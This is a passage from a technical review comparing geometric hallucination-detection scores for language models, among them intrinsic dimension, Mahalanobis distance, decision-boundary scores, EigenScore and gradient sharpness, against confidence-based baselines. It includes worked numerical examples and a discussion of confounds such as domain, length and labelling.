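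The rule depends on dimension rising to a single peak in the middle layers, as Yin and colleagues saw in Llama-2-7B. In the newer models, Wang and colleagues often found two peaks in intrinsic dimension, one in the middle layers and another, usually higher, near the output. They suggest that the first reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects details of wording that return just before the model predicts the next token. If LID follows the same pattern, choosing the layer with the highest peak will often give a layer that is too late.

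Their own method estimates one dimension per layer, rather than an LID for each answer, and uses these estimates to choose which layer to train a probe on. The steps are as follows.

1. Record the last-token hidden state of every training and validation answer at every layer.
2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's hidden states with TwoNN.
3. List the layers where the dimension is higher than at the layers on either side, starting from the input end.
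4. For each of these peaks, look ahead a fixed number of layers (seven for the larger models). Discard the peak if the dimension keeps rising from the next layer to the end of that window and ends up higher than the peak.
5. Choose the earliest peak that remains, or the earliest of all if none does.
6. Train the probe on the hidden states from that layer.

Suppose a model has ten layers with dimensions of 8, 11, 10, 12, 13, 16, 14, 12, 15 and 18, and the window is three layers. The first peak is at layer 2, with a dimension of 11. The next three layers have dimensions of 10, 12 and 13, which rise steadily and end above 11, so the method discards this peak as minor. The next peak is at layer 6, with a dimension of 16. The three layers after it have dimensions of 14, 12 and 15, so the method picks layer 6. A rule that took the highest dimension would have picked layer 10.

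With full answers, probes at the layers chosen this way averaged 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral. Probes at the layer with the highest dimension averaged 0.684 and 0.807. The choice of layer matters, since one rule based on the probe's gradients gave averages of only 0.603 and 0.744.

The dimension-based rule has only a small advantage, though, over the more obvious method of training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation data. That method also gave 0.725 for Llama, and 0.846 for Mistral. The dimension-based rule did better on two sets of document summaries, averaging 0.608 against 0.591 with Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 with Mistral. It did slightly worse with the smallest model, which had one billion parameters, at 0.706 against 0.711. The rule was faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of the Llama model compared with 30 for the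 validation method, but the saving is modest because the probe still needed 9,000 labelled answers from most of the datasets.

A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain all of LID's failure. On CoQA with Llama, where LID's AUROC was 0.506, probes at the layer with the highest dimension and probes at the first effective peak both scored 0.671, which suggests that the two rules chose the same layer. The original rule should then have chosen a nearby layer, unless LID peaked at a quite different layer from TwoNN's estimate.

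### Other tests

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested LID on a different kind of error. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions chosen because people often answer them with a popular misconception. They gave nine models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, each question's correct and incorrect answers and recorded the last token's hidden state. For each model, they treated either high or low LID as the warning sign, whichever gave the better result on the full dataset. Even with that choice, LID's AUROC ranged from 0.511 to 0.578.

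Confidence scores also did poorly on these misconceptions. On the same dataset, P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.64 and semantic entropy between 0.55 and 0.60 on the four models for which Cho and colleagues report them. LID did no better. But a very simple method that used labels scored between 0.78 and 0.94 across the nine models. It reduced each hidden state to the eight directions most closely related to correctness, then compared its distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average incorrect one. So the hidden states contained information that separated correct from incorrect answers, but LID did not capture it.

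Some of that information may reflect style. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the truthful answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones, and a trained classifier can exploit this. Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, so it cannot account for most of their result, but hedging might contribute. Their labelled method also did much worse on answers a model had generated. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, its AUROC fell from 0.957 for supplied answers to 0.688 for answers Qwen2-7B generated.

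Cho and colleagues did not closely replicate the original study. They used 20 neighbours instead of 500, and using fewer neighbours had given worse results in the original study. More importantly, the models did not write the answers. If LID rises because a model's own text mixes with human text, there is no reason to expect it to differ between two supplied answers. The result leaves the mixing hypothesis open but counts against the broader claim that falsehood itself raises LID. In a separate comparison of features that need no labels, a local dimension score reached 0.578 with Mistral-7B and 0.590 with Llama-3.2-1B, while the length of the hidden-state vector reached 0.621 and 0.608.

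Results for models that answer questions about pictures are mixed. *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection* (Shamsi, 2026) used low LID as a sign of a correct answer. On the A-OKVQA dataset, this gave an AUROC of 0.725 with one model and 0.470 with another. On ScienceQA, the AUROC with the first model was only 0.511. Using the probability each model gave to its own answers instead gave an AUROC of about 0.79 on A-OKVQA with both models. Each test had just 60 questions, so an AUROC of 0.725 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between 0.725 and 0.79 could easily be due to chance. The drop from 0.725 to around 0.5 is less likely to be due to chance.

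This instability may arise partly because intrinsic dimension depends on features of the text that are only sometimes related to truth. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) found that measures of intrinsic dimension correlate closely with the variety of words in a text, and that text length confounds many comparisons.

The clearest recent support for the original idea comes from image generation. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that faulty images from diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, had a higher LID than correct ones. The study estimated LID from the generator's denoising error rather than from distances to neighbours. A similar estimate for language models would have to come from the model itself, not from a reference set of a few thousand answers.

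## Do distance and spread scores detect errors better than confidence?

LID discards the size of distances. Scores that use it have done better than LID in comparisons with confidence, although some of them are confidence scores in a different form.

### Distance from familiar text

For a model trained on a single task, the training data are a natural reference set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses the training data this way in tests on a model that writes short summaries of BBC news articles. When it was given CNN articles instead, the model sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

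They averaged the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of each summary and measured the Mahalanobis distance of this average from those of 10,000 reference summaries. They then subtracted the distance from a background set of general web text:

RMD(x) = MD(x) − MD₀(x)

Both distances are squared. A summary with a squared distance of 900 from the BBC set and 1,000 from the background set has a relative distance of −100, so it looks more like BBC material than like web text in general.

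Relative distance distinguished unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles very well, with an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity scored 0.424, which is worse than guessing, because the model was more confident on the unfamiliar articles.

To test how well each score predicts summary quality, Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of texts from four sources. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. On BBC articles alone, tau was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for relative distance. On all four sources together, it was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for relative distance and 0.415 for the two combined. This is probably because distance shows which source a text came from, and the model summarizes some sources worse than others. Distance therefore improved on confidence alone when the sources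 were mixed, but it was a poor predictor of which familiar articles the model would summarize badly.

### Distance from correct answers

A general-purpose model has no such narrow training set. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested similar distances on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When they used one averaged hidden state per answer, most results were close to random. A plausible reason, given in *Rainproof* (2022), is that the hidden states of texts form several clusters, so a single mean describes them badly. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports that results also depend heavily on the model that produces the vectors.

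Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by measuring each token separately. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect the hidden states of all tokens in answers that the model got right, and compute their mean and covariance at each layer.
2. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance from that mean at each layer, and average over the tokens.
3. Reduce the resulting list of layer scores to ten numbers.
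4. Use a linear regression, fitted to answers of known quality, to turn these numbers into one score.

They also tried adding the probability of the whole answer as an input to the regression. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama with the relative version of the distance. This ratio measures how much the average quality improves as the answers with the worst scores are discarded. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking.

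| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.687 | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.277 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Perplexity | 0.689 | 0.450 | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.259 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.669 | 0.416 | 0.466 | 0.171 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| Token distance | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.542 | 0.251 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Token distance and answer probability | 0.702 | 0.419 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

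Distance alone did worse than answer probability on the first four datasets, and much worse on TriviaQA. It did better on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). Combining the two beat probability alone on four datasets, by a wide margin on GSM8K and MMLU, but did worse on CoQA and SciQ.

The comparison gives distance an advantage, because the regression was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the confidence scores used no labels. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on other datasets, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, well below answer probability, but only to 0.681 on MMLU. Another rule for combining distance with probability did better in this test, scoring 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU.

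They also checked individual factual claims in longer texts by Mistral 7B. The best score based on output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.716, distance had 0.647, and the best combination had 0.750. The gain of 0.034 is a direct estimate of what distance added to a good confidence score, though the combination again relied on labels.

### Distance from choosing another token

Liu and colleagues measure distance at the last step of next-token prediction, where they need no labels or neighbours. For a final hidden state z, the logit (raw score) of token v is w_v · z + b_v, where w_v is the token's weight vector and b_v is a constant. The model's top choice is ĉ.

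Their first score, NCI, measures how closely the hidden state points in the direction of the top token's weight vector:

NCI = cos(w_ĉ, z − μ) · ‖w_ĉ‖

In this formula, μ is the mean hidden state over the training data. The second score, fDBD, uses the boundary between the top token and a rival c, which is the set of hidden states where the two have equal logits. The distance from z to that boundary is

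D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The detector averages this distance over the k rivals with the highest logits and divides the result by ‖z − μ‖. Liu and colleagues then average both scores separately over all the answer's tokens and treat a low average as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Liu and colleagues cannot compute μ for a language model, so they replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. In the Llama model they tested, every b_v is zero, so all the logits are equal at the origin and μ is 0. NCI then reduces to the top logit divided by the length of z. They also tried using the mean computed from the training questions of CSQA, a commonsense benchmark. This version did worse, with an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.661 for the origin and 0.632 for perplexity.

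Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" with the weight vector (2, 3) and "Lyon" with (−1, −1). The constants are zero and the hidden state is (1, 0). The logits are then 2 and −1, and softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 95.3%. NCI is 2/1 = 2. The weight vectors differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, and the logits differ by 3, so the distance to the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6. The hidden state has length 1, so dividing by its length leaves the distance at 0.6.

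The numerator, 3, is the gap between the two logits, which equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, ln(0.953/0.047). This holds for any pair of tokens in a vocabulary of any size, so the numerator of fDBD can be computed from the output probabilities alone, and the full score is confidence rescaled by two lengths.

The first of these is the length of the hidden state. If the hidden state doubles to (2, 0), the logit gap doubles to 6 and the probability of "Paris" rises to 99.8%, but NCI stays at 2 and the boundary score at 0.6. Llama and Qwen models normalize the hidden state just before this step, so its length probably varies much less than in the example. The second is the distance between the weight vectors. A rival with the vector (−1, 3) would have the same logit as "Lyon", and so the same probability. But its vector is only 3 units from that of "Paris", so its boundary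 would be 1 unit away instead of 0.6.

### How much does the rescaling add?

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on CSQA, GSM8K and the multiple-choice algebra questions in AQuA. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and an answer counted as a hallucination if the final letter or number was wrong, even if the cause was an arithmetic slip. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of ten baselines in each row.

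| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Best baseline | NCI | fDBD, all rivals | fDBD, tuned k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
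| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.782 |

Both the tuned and untuned boundary scores beat the best baseline in every row, the tuned one by 0.010 to 0.045. This is more impressive than the small margins make it look, because five different baselines were the strongest across the six rows, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. The scores add almost no running time. On Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, the untuned boundary score beat three probability-based baselines by 0.037 to 0.072. But AQuA has only 254 questions, so an AUROC of 0.76 there has a standard error of about 0.03.

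It is less clear that geometry produced the improvement, because Liu and colleagues did not test the plain logit gap, without the two lengths. The gap separates highly probable tokens much more than perplexity does. When a token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its surprisal falls by only 0.01, but its logit gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 if it has a single rival. In a long chain of reasoning, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, averaging the gaps might therefore beat perplexity without any rescaling.

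Some of the baselines also look weak. Maximum softmax probability scored between 0.499 and 0.508 on all three datasets with Qwen, although other scores from the same probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.74. The methods that compare several answers used only three. If semantic entropy uses counts, three answers allow only three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10), so the ranking is coarse. Liu and colleagues also tried five and ten answers with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between answers. Its AUROC on AQuA stayed at about 0.66, so the number of answers was not the problem for that method. They suggest that comparing answers works poorly for reasoning because many valid paths lead to the same result.

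NCI also beat perplexity on open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, scoring 0.682 to perplexity's 0.638. But Liu and colleagues caution that this advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long, so the score averages over little evidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues' distances also did relatively badly on TriviaQA and well on GSM8K, so both kinds of score may be more useful for long answers than for short factual ones.

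### Spread across repeated answers

EigenScore measures the distances between several answers to the same question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced it as a measure of a model's consistency with itself. They sample K answers, take a hidden state from each and compute the K × K covariance matrix of these vectors. The score is the average log of the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which measure the spread in different directions:

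EigenScore = (1/K) · Σ ln(λᵢ + α)

The small constant α avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose two answers have vectors of length 1 after centring, with cosine similarity s. The eigenvalues are then 1 + s and 1 − s. With α = 0.001, the score is −0.1 when s is 0.5, −1.9 when s is 0.99 and −3.1 when the vectors are identical.

Semantic entropy also measures disagreement among sampled answers, but it uses a second language model to decide which answers agree. EigenScore instead uses distances between hidden states, so it can measure degrees of difference and needs no second model. Like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the lowest possible score. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme values in the hidden states during generation, which makes the model less overconfident.

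In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, EigenScore and semantic entropy scored similarly on most question-answering datasets, for example 0.402 and 0.416 on CoQA, and 0.430 and 0.424 on GSM8K. This is consistent with the two measuring nearly the same thing.

How researchers label answers can change whether distance and spread scores detect errors better than confidence. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels based on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, with labels from a language model judge. The table gives average AUROCs over three question-answering datasets.

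| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore detected errors better than semantic entropy for both models when the overlap rule labeled the answers, but worse for both when the judge did. The judge's labels are probably more reliable. Three people checked 200 answers, and the judge agreed with them much more often than the overlap rule did, although the sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and the rule disagreed. Perplexity also did worse with the judge's labels for Mistral, so unreliable labels can make a confidence score look better than it is, as well as a geometric one.

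### Answers that are confidently wrong

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, try to detect errors that a model repeats with confidence, which they call stubborn hallucinations. They propose that a model learns well-supported facts from many contexts, so small changes to its weights barely affect those facts. The same changes should affect memorized errors more.

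The loss here is the surprisal of the model's own answer, and its gradient shows how the loss would change if the weights changed. In a "flat" region the gradient changes little after a small disturbance, while in a "sharp" one it changes a lot. To test for this, Liew and colleagues first have the model answer the question, and a separate program picks out the main name in the answer. They compute the gradient of the loss for that name, using the weights of the final layer. Then they add random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens and compute the gradient again. If g is the original gradient and g′ the one with noise, the score is

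S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′))

If g is (3, 4) and noise turns it into (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If noise turns it into (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 5.

The gradient score concerns how the loss changes with the weights, which is a different kind of geometry from distances between neighbours. To test it on confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions with highly consistent answers. The gradient score had the highest AUROC in all six combinations of two Llama models and three datasets. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it led the next-best method by about 0.12 with both models. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, it led a version of semantic entropy by only 0.766 to 0.761. That version could not have scored so high if every question's five answers had fully agreed, so the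 filter left some useful variation in confidence.

Results are similar on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.39 with three models, so it tended to rate false answers as safer than true ones. The gradient score reached 0.66 to 0.70. However, a score based on asking the model whether its answer is false nearly matched the gradient score with two of the models, at 0.689 against 0.699 and 0.647 against 0.658.

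The gradient score's lead also depends on how answers are labelled. On the full datasets, it ranked first in all 12 comparisons when Liew and colleagues labelled answers by how close they were in meaning to a reference answer. When they used word overlap instead, another method beat it in six. They attribute the difference to the overlap rule rejecting correct paraphrases. That explanation is reasonable, but they did not check either set of labels against human judgement.

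The sharpness explanation has some direct support. Liew and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss for 50 facts and 50 confident errors, and it was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors. Curvature also correlated with their score at 0.86. But curvature depends on confidence too. With two possible tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. That is 0.048 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.020 at 0.98, a ratio of 2.4. Liew and colleagues required only that every answer have a probability above 0.8, so differences in confidence alone could produce a gap of this size. They would need to match facts and errors on probability to show that the errors really lie in sharper regions.

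The score also depends on confidence, because the length of g shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its answer. This use of g does not match the theory, which assumes that g is zero before the noise. Under that assumption, the score would be zero for every answer.

The noise is hard to reconcile with a theory about small disturbances because, at the default setting, it was 14 times as large as the original token vectors in Llama-3-8B and 47 times as large in Mistral-7B. Liew and colleagues see the score's stability under such noise as evidence that the difference between facts and errors is a large-scale feature of the model. They report that the AUROC varies by less than 0.02 across noise levels, but their figures for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD range from 0.692 to 0.798.

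They also tried other disturbances. A blank prompt did better than noise in three of six tests and nearly as well in the others. The results for the prompt "Please answer this:" match those for noise to four decimal places in all six, which suggests a copying error. Together, these checks make it doubtful that the score measures local curvature. The score may still be a useful detector, and it was about ten times as fast as EigenScore. But it needs access to the model's weights, works only for answers built around a name, and may flag rare facts that the model has memorized correctly.

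### Borderline cases

Nearest-neighbour features might also help where confidence is neither high nor low, so geometry could be worth using for a minority of cases even if it adds little on average. *DillanJC/geometric_safety_features* is an open-source package that computes such features. Its developer reports an improvement of 12.5% on borderline cases and 11.4% on unsafe ones. These figures are so close that they give little support to the idea that geometry helps mainly on borderline cases.

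The most consistent feature was the standard deviation of the distances to a point's neighbours. In the earlier worked example, this is 0.19 for point A (LID 3.5) and 0.04 for point B (LID 22.6), so at a fixed scale the feature tends to be high where LID is low. If a high value indicates an error, the result suggests that false answers have a lower LID, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found.

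These are a developer's own results for self-published software, so they are weak evidence. Also, whenever researchers define borderline cases by confidence score, confidence varies little among those cases and cannot explain much. Almost any other informative feature will then seem to add more than it does elsewhere. To rule this out, researchers could compare the neighbour features with other additions, such as semantic entropy or answer length, on the same borderline cases and on data not used to choose the features.

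## What else do geometric scores respond to?

A score can separate true answers from false ones in a benchmark by measuring only a property that happens to correlate with truth there, such as the topic of the question or the length of the answer.

A score that responds only to a question's topic can appear to detect hallucinations. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, labelled 900 answers from three models by hand. Of the answers to HotpotQA questions, 72% were false, compared with 30% for TriviaQA. If a test pooled equal numbers of answers from the two datasets, about 70% of the false answers and 28% of the true ones would come from HotpotQA. A score that only distinguished HotpotQA questions from TriviaQA questions would have an AUROC of 0.71 on this test, about as good as many of the detectors described so far. Within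 either dataset, its AUROC would be 0.5.

### Three scores for a single text

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) altered answers in controlled ways to see which changes affected three geometric scores. Each score needs only one text and no reference set.

The hidden score measures how widely the hidden states of a text's m tokens spread out at a given layer. It uses an m × m matrix that holds the dot product of every pair of hidden states. If the eigenvalues of this matrix are λ₁ to λₘ, then

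HS = (1/m) · Σ ln λᵢ

EigenScore has nearly the same formula, but it compares several answers to one question, whereas the hidden score compares the tokens of one text.

Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues but first divides each by their total:

ME = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

Suppose a text has two tokens whose hidden states have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the hidden score is −0.14 and the matrix entropy is 0.56. If the similarity rises to 0.9, the scores fall to −0.83 and 0.20. Both scores are higher when the hidden states are less similar. Doubling the length of the hidden states raises the hidden score by 1.39 but leaves matrix entropy unchanged.

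The attention score uses a different part of the model. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on itself and on the tokens before it. A head expresses this as weights that add up to 1. The attention score is the average logarithm of the weight that each token gives to itself:

AS = (1/mn) · Σ Σ ln aⱼⱼ

Here n is the number of heads, aⱼⱼ is the attention weight from token j to itself in one head, and the sums run over all heads and tokens. The score would be −0.69 if all these weights were 0.5, and −2.30 if they were all 0.1. Earlier work had linked hallucinations to high hidden scores and high attention scores.

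### Errors in three domains

Yeats and colleagues wrote 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications, 70 questions about the year of a historical event and 80 about how often a word appeared in a sequence. Every reply had the same form, such as "The answer to 'What is 4 x 3?' is 12." They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question and reply as if it had written the reply, and recorded the model's hidden states and attention weights.

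The false replies were made by changing the number. The largest errors were 100 to 999 in mathematics, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting. The table gives the AUROCs for these errors.

| Score | Mathematics | History | Counting | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

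These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from whichever of the 32 layers gave the best result. The best layer was near the output for mathematics but in the middle of the model for history, so a detector that used one layer for every subject would do worse.

The hidden score falls from 0.92 in mathematics to 0.57 in the pooled test partly because it works less well in the other two domains and partly because the pooled test compares answers across domains. If the three domains are equally large, a randomly chosen false answer and a randomly chosen true one come from the same domain a third of the time. If scores also differ so much between domains that the domains alone determine the result of every cross-domain comparison, the false answer will, on average, have the higher score in half of those comparisons. The pooled AUROC is then a third of the average within-domain AUROC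 plus two thirds of 0.5, so even a score that worked perfectly within each domain would reach only 0.67. For the hidden score, this calculation gives 0.57, the same value Yeats and colleagues found. It gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, which are also close to the actual results.

### True statements with high scores

Yeats and colleagues also changed the replies in other ways. The table gives pooled AUROCs for the strongest version of each change.

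| Change to the exchange | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" before the answer | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Question from another domain | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Reply repeated with conflicting answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Reply cut off after 70% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

They describe the first change as a test of low confidence, with "probably" and "maybe" as milder versions. But "not" makes the reply false, so these figures are weak evidence of how the scores respond to hedging.

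The second change makes a reply irrelevant without making it false. For example, the reply "The answer to 'What is 4 x 3?' is 12" is true whatever the user asked. Yet the hidden score and the attention score detected irrelevant replies much better than false ones. One possible reason is that only a normal reply repeats the user's question word for word, so many of its tokens resemble earlier ones.

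Yeats and colleagues interpret the last two changes as incoherence and incompleteness. Length could explain much of both results, because repeating a reply lengthens it and cutting it off shortens it. The hidden and attention scores fell for the longer replies and rose for the shorter ones, while matrix entropy did the opposite. The formulas give some reason to expect this. The highest possible matrix entropy is ln m, which grows with the number of tokens. If each token divided its attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens, the attention score would be −1.51 for a 10-token text and −2.12 for a 20-token text. To separate coherence from length, the researchers would have needed a coherent reply as long as the incoherent one.

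### Correcting for the domain

To remove the differences between domains, Yeats and colleagues compare each reply with altered versions of itself. They change the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, compute the score f for each version, and take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these six scores. The normalized score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ

Suppose a true answer in mathematics has a score of 3.0, and its altered versions have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A true answer in history has a score of 8.0, and its altered versions have a mean of 8.5 and the same standard deviation. Both normalized scores are −5, although the original scores are far apart.

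The idea is that a true answer should score lower than its altered versions, while a false answer should not. In Yeats and colleagues' example, the true answer 12 is compared with false ones such as 13, 9 and 15, while the false answer 11 is compared with 12, 8 and 14. For the smallest errors in the pooled test, normalization raised the AUROC of the hidden score and matrix entropy from about 0.56 to 0.96, and that of the attention score by 0.34 to 0.89.

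The method requires locating the answer in the text, which Yeats and colleagues suggest another language model could do. It also requires suitable alternatives. Adding 1 works for numbers, but for a question about an actor, someone would have to supply other plausible actors. In this test, the alternatives suited the errors unusually well. The smallest counting errors were always off by 1, so the altered versions of those false answers always included the true one. The same was true of about 60% of the small history errors and a third of the small mathematics errors. The method also separated larger errors well, so this overlap cannot explain all of its success.

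A confidence score could make the same comparison by measuring how much probability the model assigns to 12 relative to 13, 9 and 15. This would require the same alternatives and the same knowledge of where the answer is. Yeats and colleagues did not test such a score, so the gain may come from comparing alternatives rather than from geometry. Many of their false answers were also numbers that the model would have been unlikely to write. The model often assigns higher probability to its own errors, which may make them harder to detect.

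### Domain and style in embeddings

The same problem arises with a separate encoder. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Javier Marín subtracts the embedding of a question from the embedding of its answer. He averages these difference vectors over known good answers to get a typical direction, then scores a new answer by the cosine similarity between its own difference vector and that direction.

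Within a domain, the reported AUROCs range from 0.76 to 0.99, although a third dataset, of dialogues, reached only 0.68. When the typical direction came from one dataset and the test answers from another, the average AUROC was 0.50. The typical directions of different datasets were almost at right angles (average cosine similarity −0.07), so a direction learned from one dataset was almost no help in classifying answers from another.

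Marín suggests that benchmarks capture how models write when told to make things up. GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers in HaluEval, the source of two of the datasets, when asked for plausible falsehoods. For comparison, Marín assembled 142 questions about finance, medicine and law with false answers written by a person, such as the claim that the FDIC is the "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A single direction for all three subjects gave an AUROC of 0.96.

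However, the true answers in that comparison came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the score may have distinguished a model's prose from a person's. The explanation also does not fit TruthfulQA, the third dataset. People wrote both its true and false answers, yet the direction learned there also failed to transfer.

A simpler score, the angle between question and answer, had an AUROC of 0.478 on TruthfulQA. Marín concludes that embeddings cannot reveal factual errors that stay on topic, because "Lyon is the capital of France" uses nearly the same words in the same context as the true sentence. This argument is a good reason to doubt separate encoders, but it does not apply to the hidden states of the model under test, where probes can often separate true answers from false ones.

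Style also affects intrinsic dimension. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) estimated the dimension of the token clouds of more than 170,000 texts. The average was about 7.5 to 8 for scientific and medical writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, forum answers and fiction. Dimension was higher in texts with a varied vocabulary and lower in repetitive ones. A detector that treated high dimension as a warning would therefore tend to flag fiction before a fabricated medical abstract.

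### Uncertainty

Uncertainty is the most important rival explanation, because confidence scores already measure it with little computation. Viswanathan and colleagues tested how closely uncertainty follows the dimension of a text's token cloud. They used the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from Pile10k, so that differences in length would not affect the result. In all four models they tested, texts with a higher dimension also tended to have a higher average surprisal. For OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 when they estimated dimension from each token's two nearest neighbours and 0.73 when they used more distant ones.

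They explain the link in three steps, with correlations from Llama 3 8B.

1. A linear calculation turns the final hidden states into logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens. The cloud of logits should therefore have a similar dimension to the cloud of hidden states. The correlation between the two dimensions, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.98.
2. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Where the logits vary in more directions, these probabilities tend to have a higher entropy. The correlation was 0.6.
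3. Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects on average. Over 1,024 tokens, the expected and actual surprisal were nearly equal.

The link appears even in early layers, probably because a text with a high dimension there tends to have a high dimension in the last layer too.

The second step is the least certain. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate it with a simple case with D possible next tokens, where every set of probabilities that adds to 1 is equally likely. The average entropy is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D, which is 0.5 for two tokens, 1.93 for ten and 2.60 for twenty. Real logits need not behave this way, and the researchers say a general proof remains open.

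Pedashenko and colleagues give counterexamples proving that dimension does not determine entropy. Making every hidden state five times as long leaves the dimension unchanged but can change the entropy a great deal. Two tokens with logits of 1 and 0 have probabilities of 73% and 27%, and an entropy of 0.58. Multiplying the logits by five raises the first token's probability to 99.3% and lowers the entropy to 0.04. Dimension and entropy could still be strongly linked in practice. Normalization, for example, keeps Llama's hidden states from varying this freely in length.

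Pedashenko and colleagues also found that dimension correlates only weakly with a model's loss divided by text length. They conclude that dimension and loss are essentially unrelated once length is accounted for. But length cannot explain the result of Viswanathan and colleagues, because all their texts had the same number of tokens. The two studies used different texts and estimators, and it is still unclear which difference matters.

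The link also varies between layers of the same model. Viswanathan and colleagues used the Tuned Lens to read provisional next-token predictions from the middle layers. Around layer 20 of Llama, higher dimension went with lower entropy (correlation about −0.5). The results are weaker still for last-token hidden states from many prompts. Earlier studies of OPT-6.7B found correlations with surprisal of 0.51 or 0.13, depending on the estimator, and a comparison across several models found −0.46, which could have been due to chance. Yin and colleagues' LID score uses last-token hidden states, so the strong correlation for token clouds does not show that their score is just another measure of surprisal.

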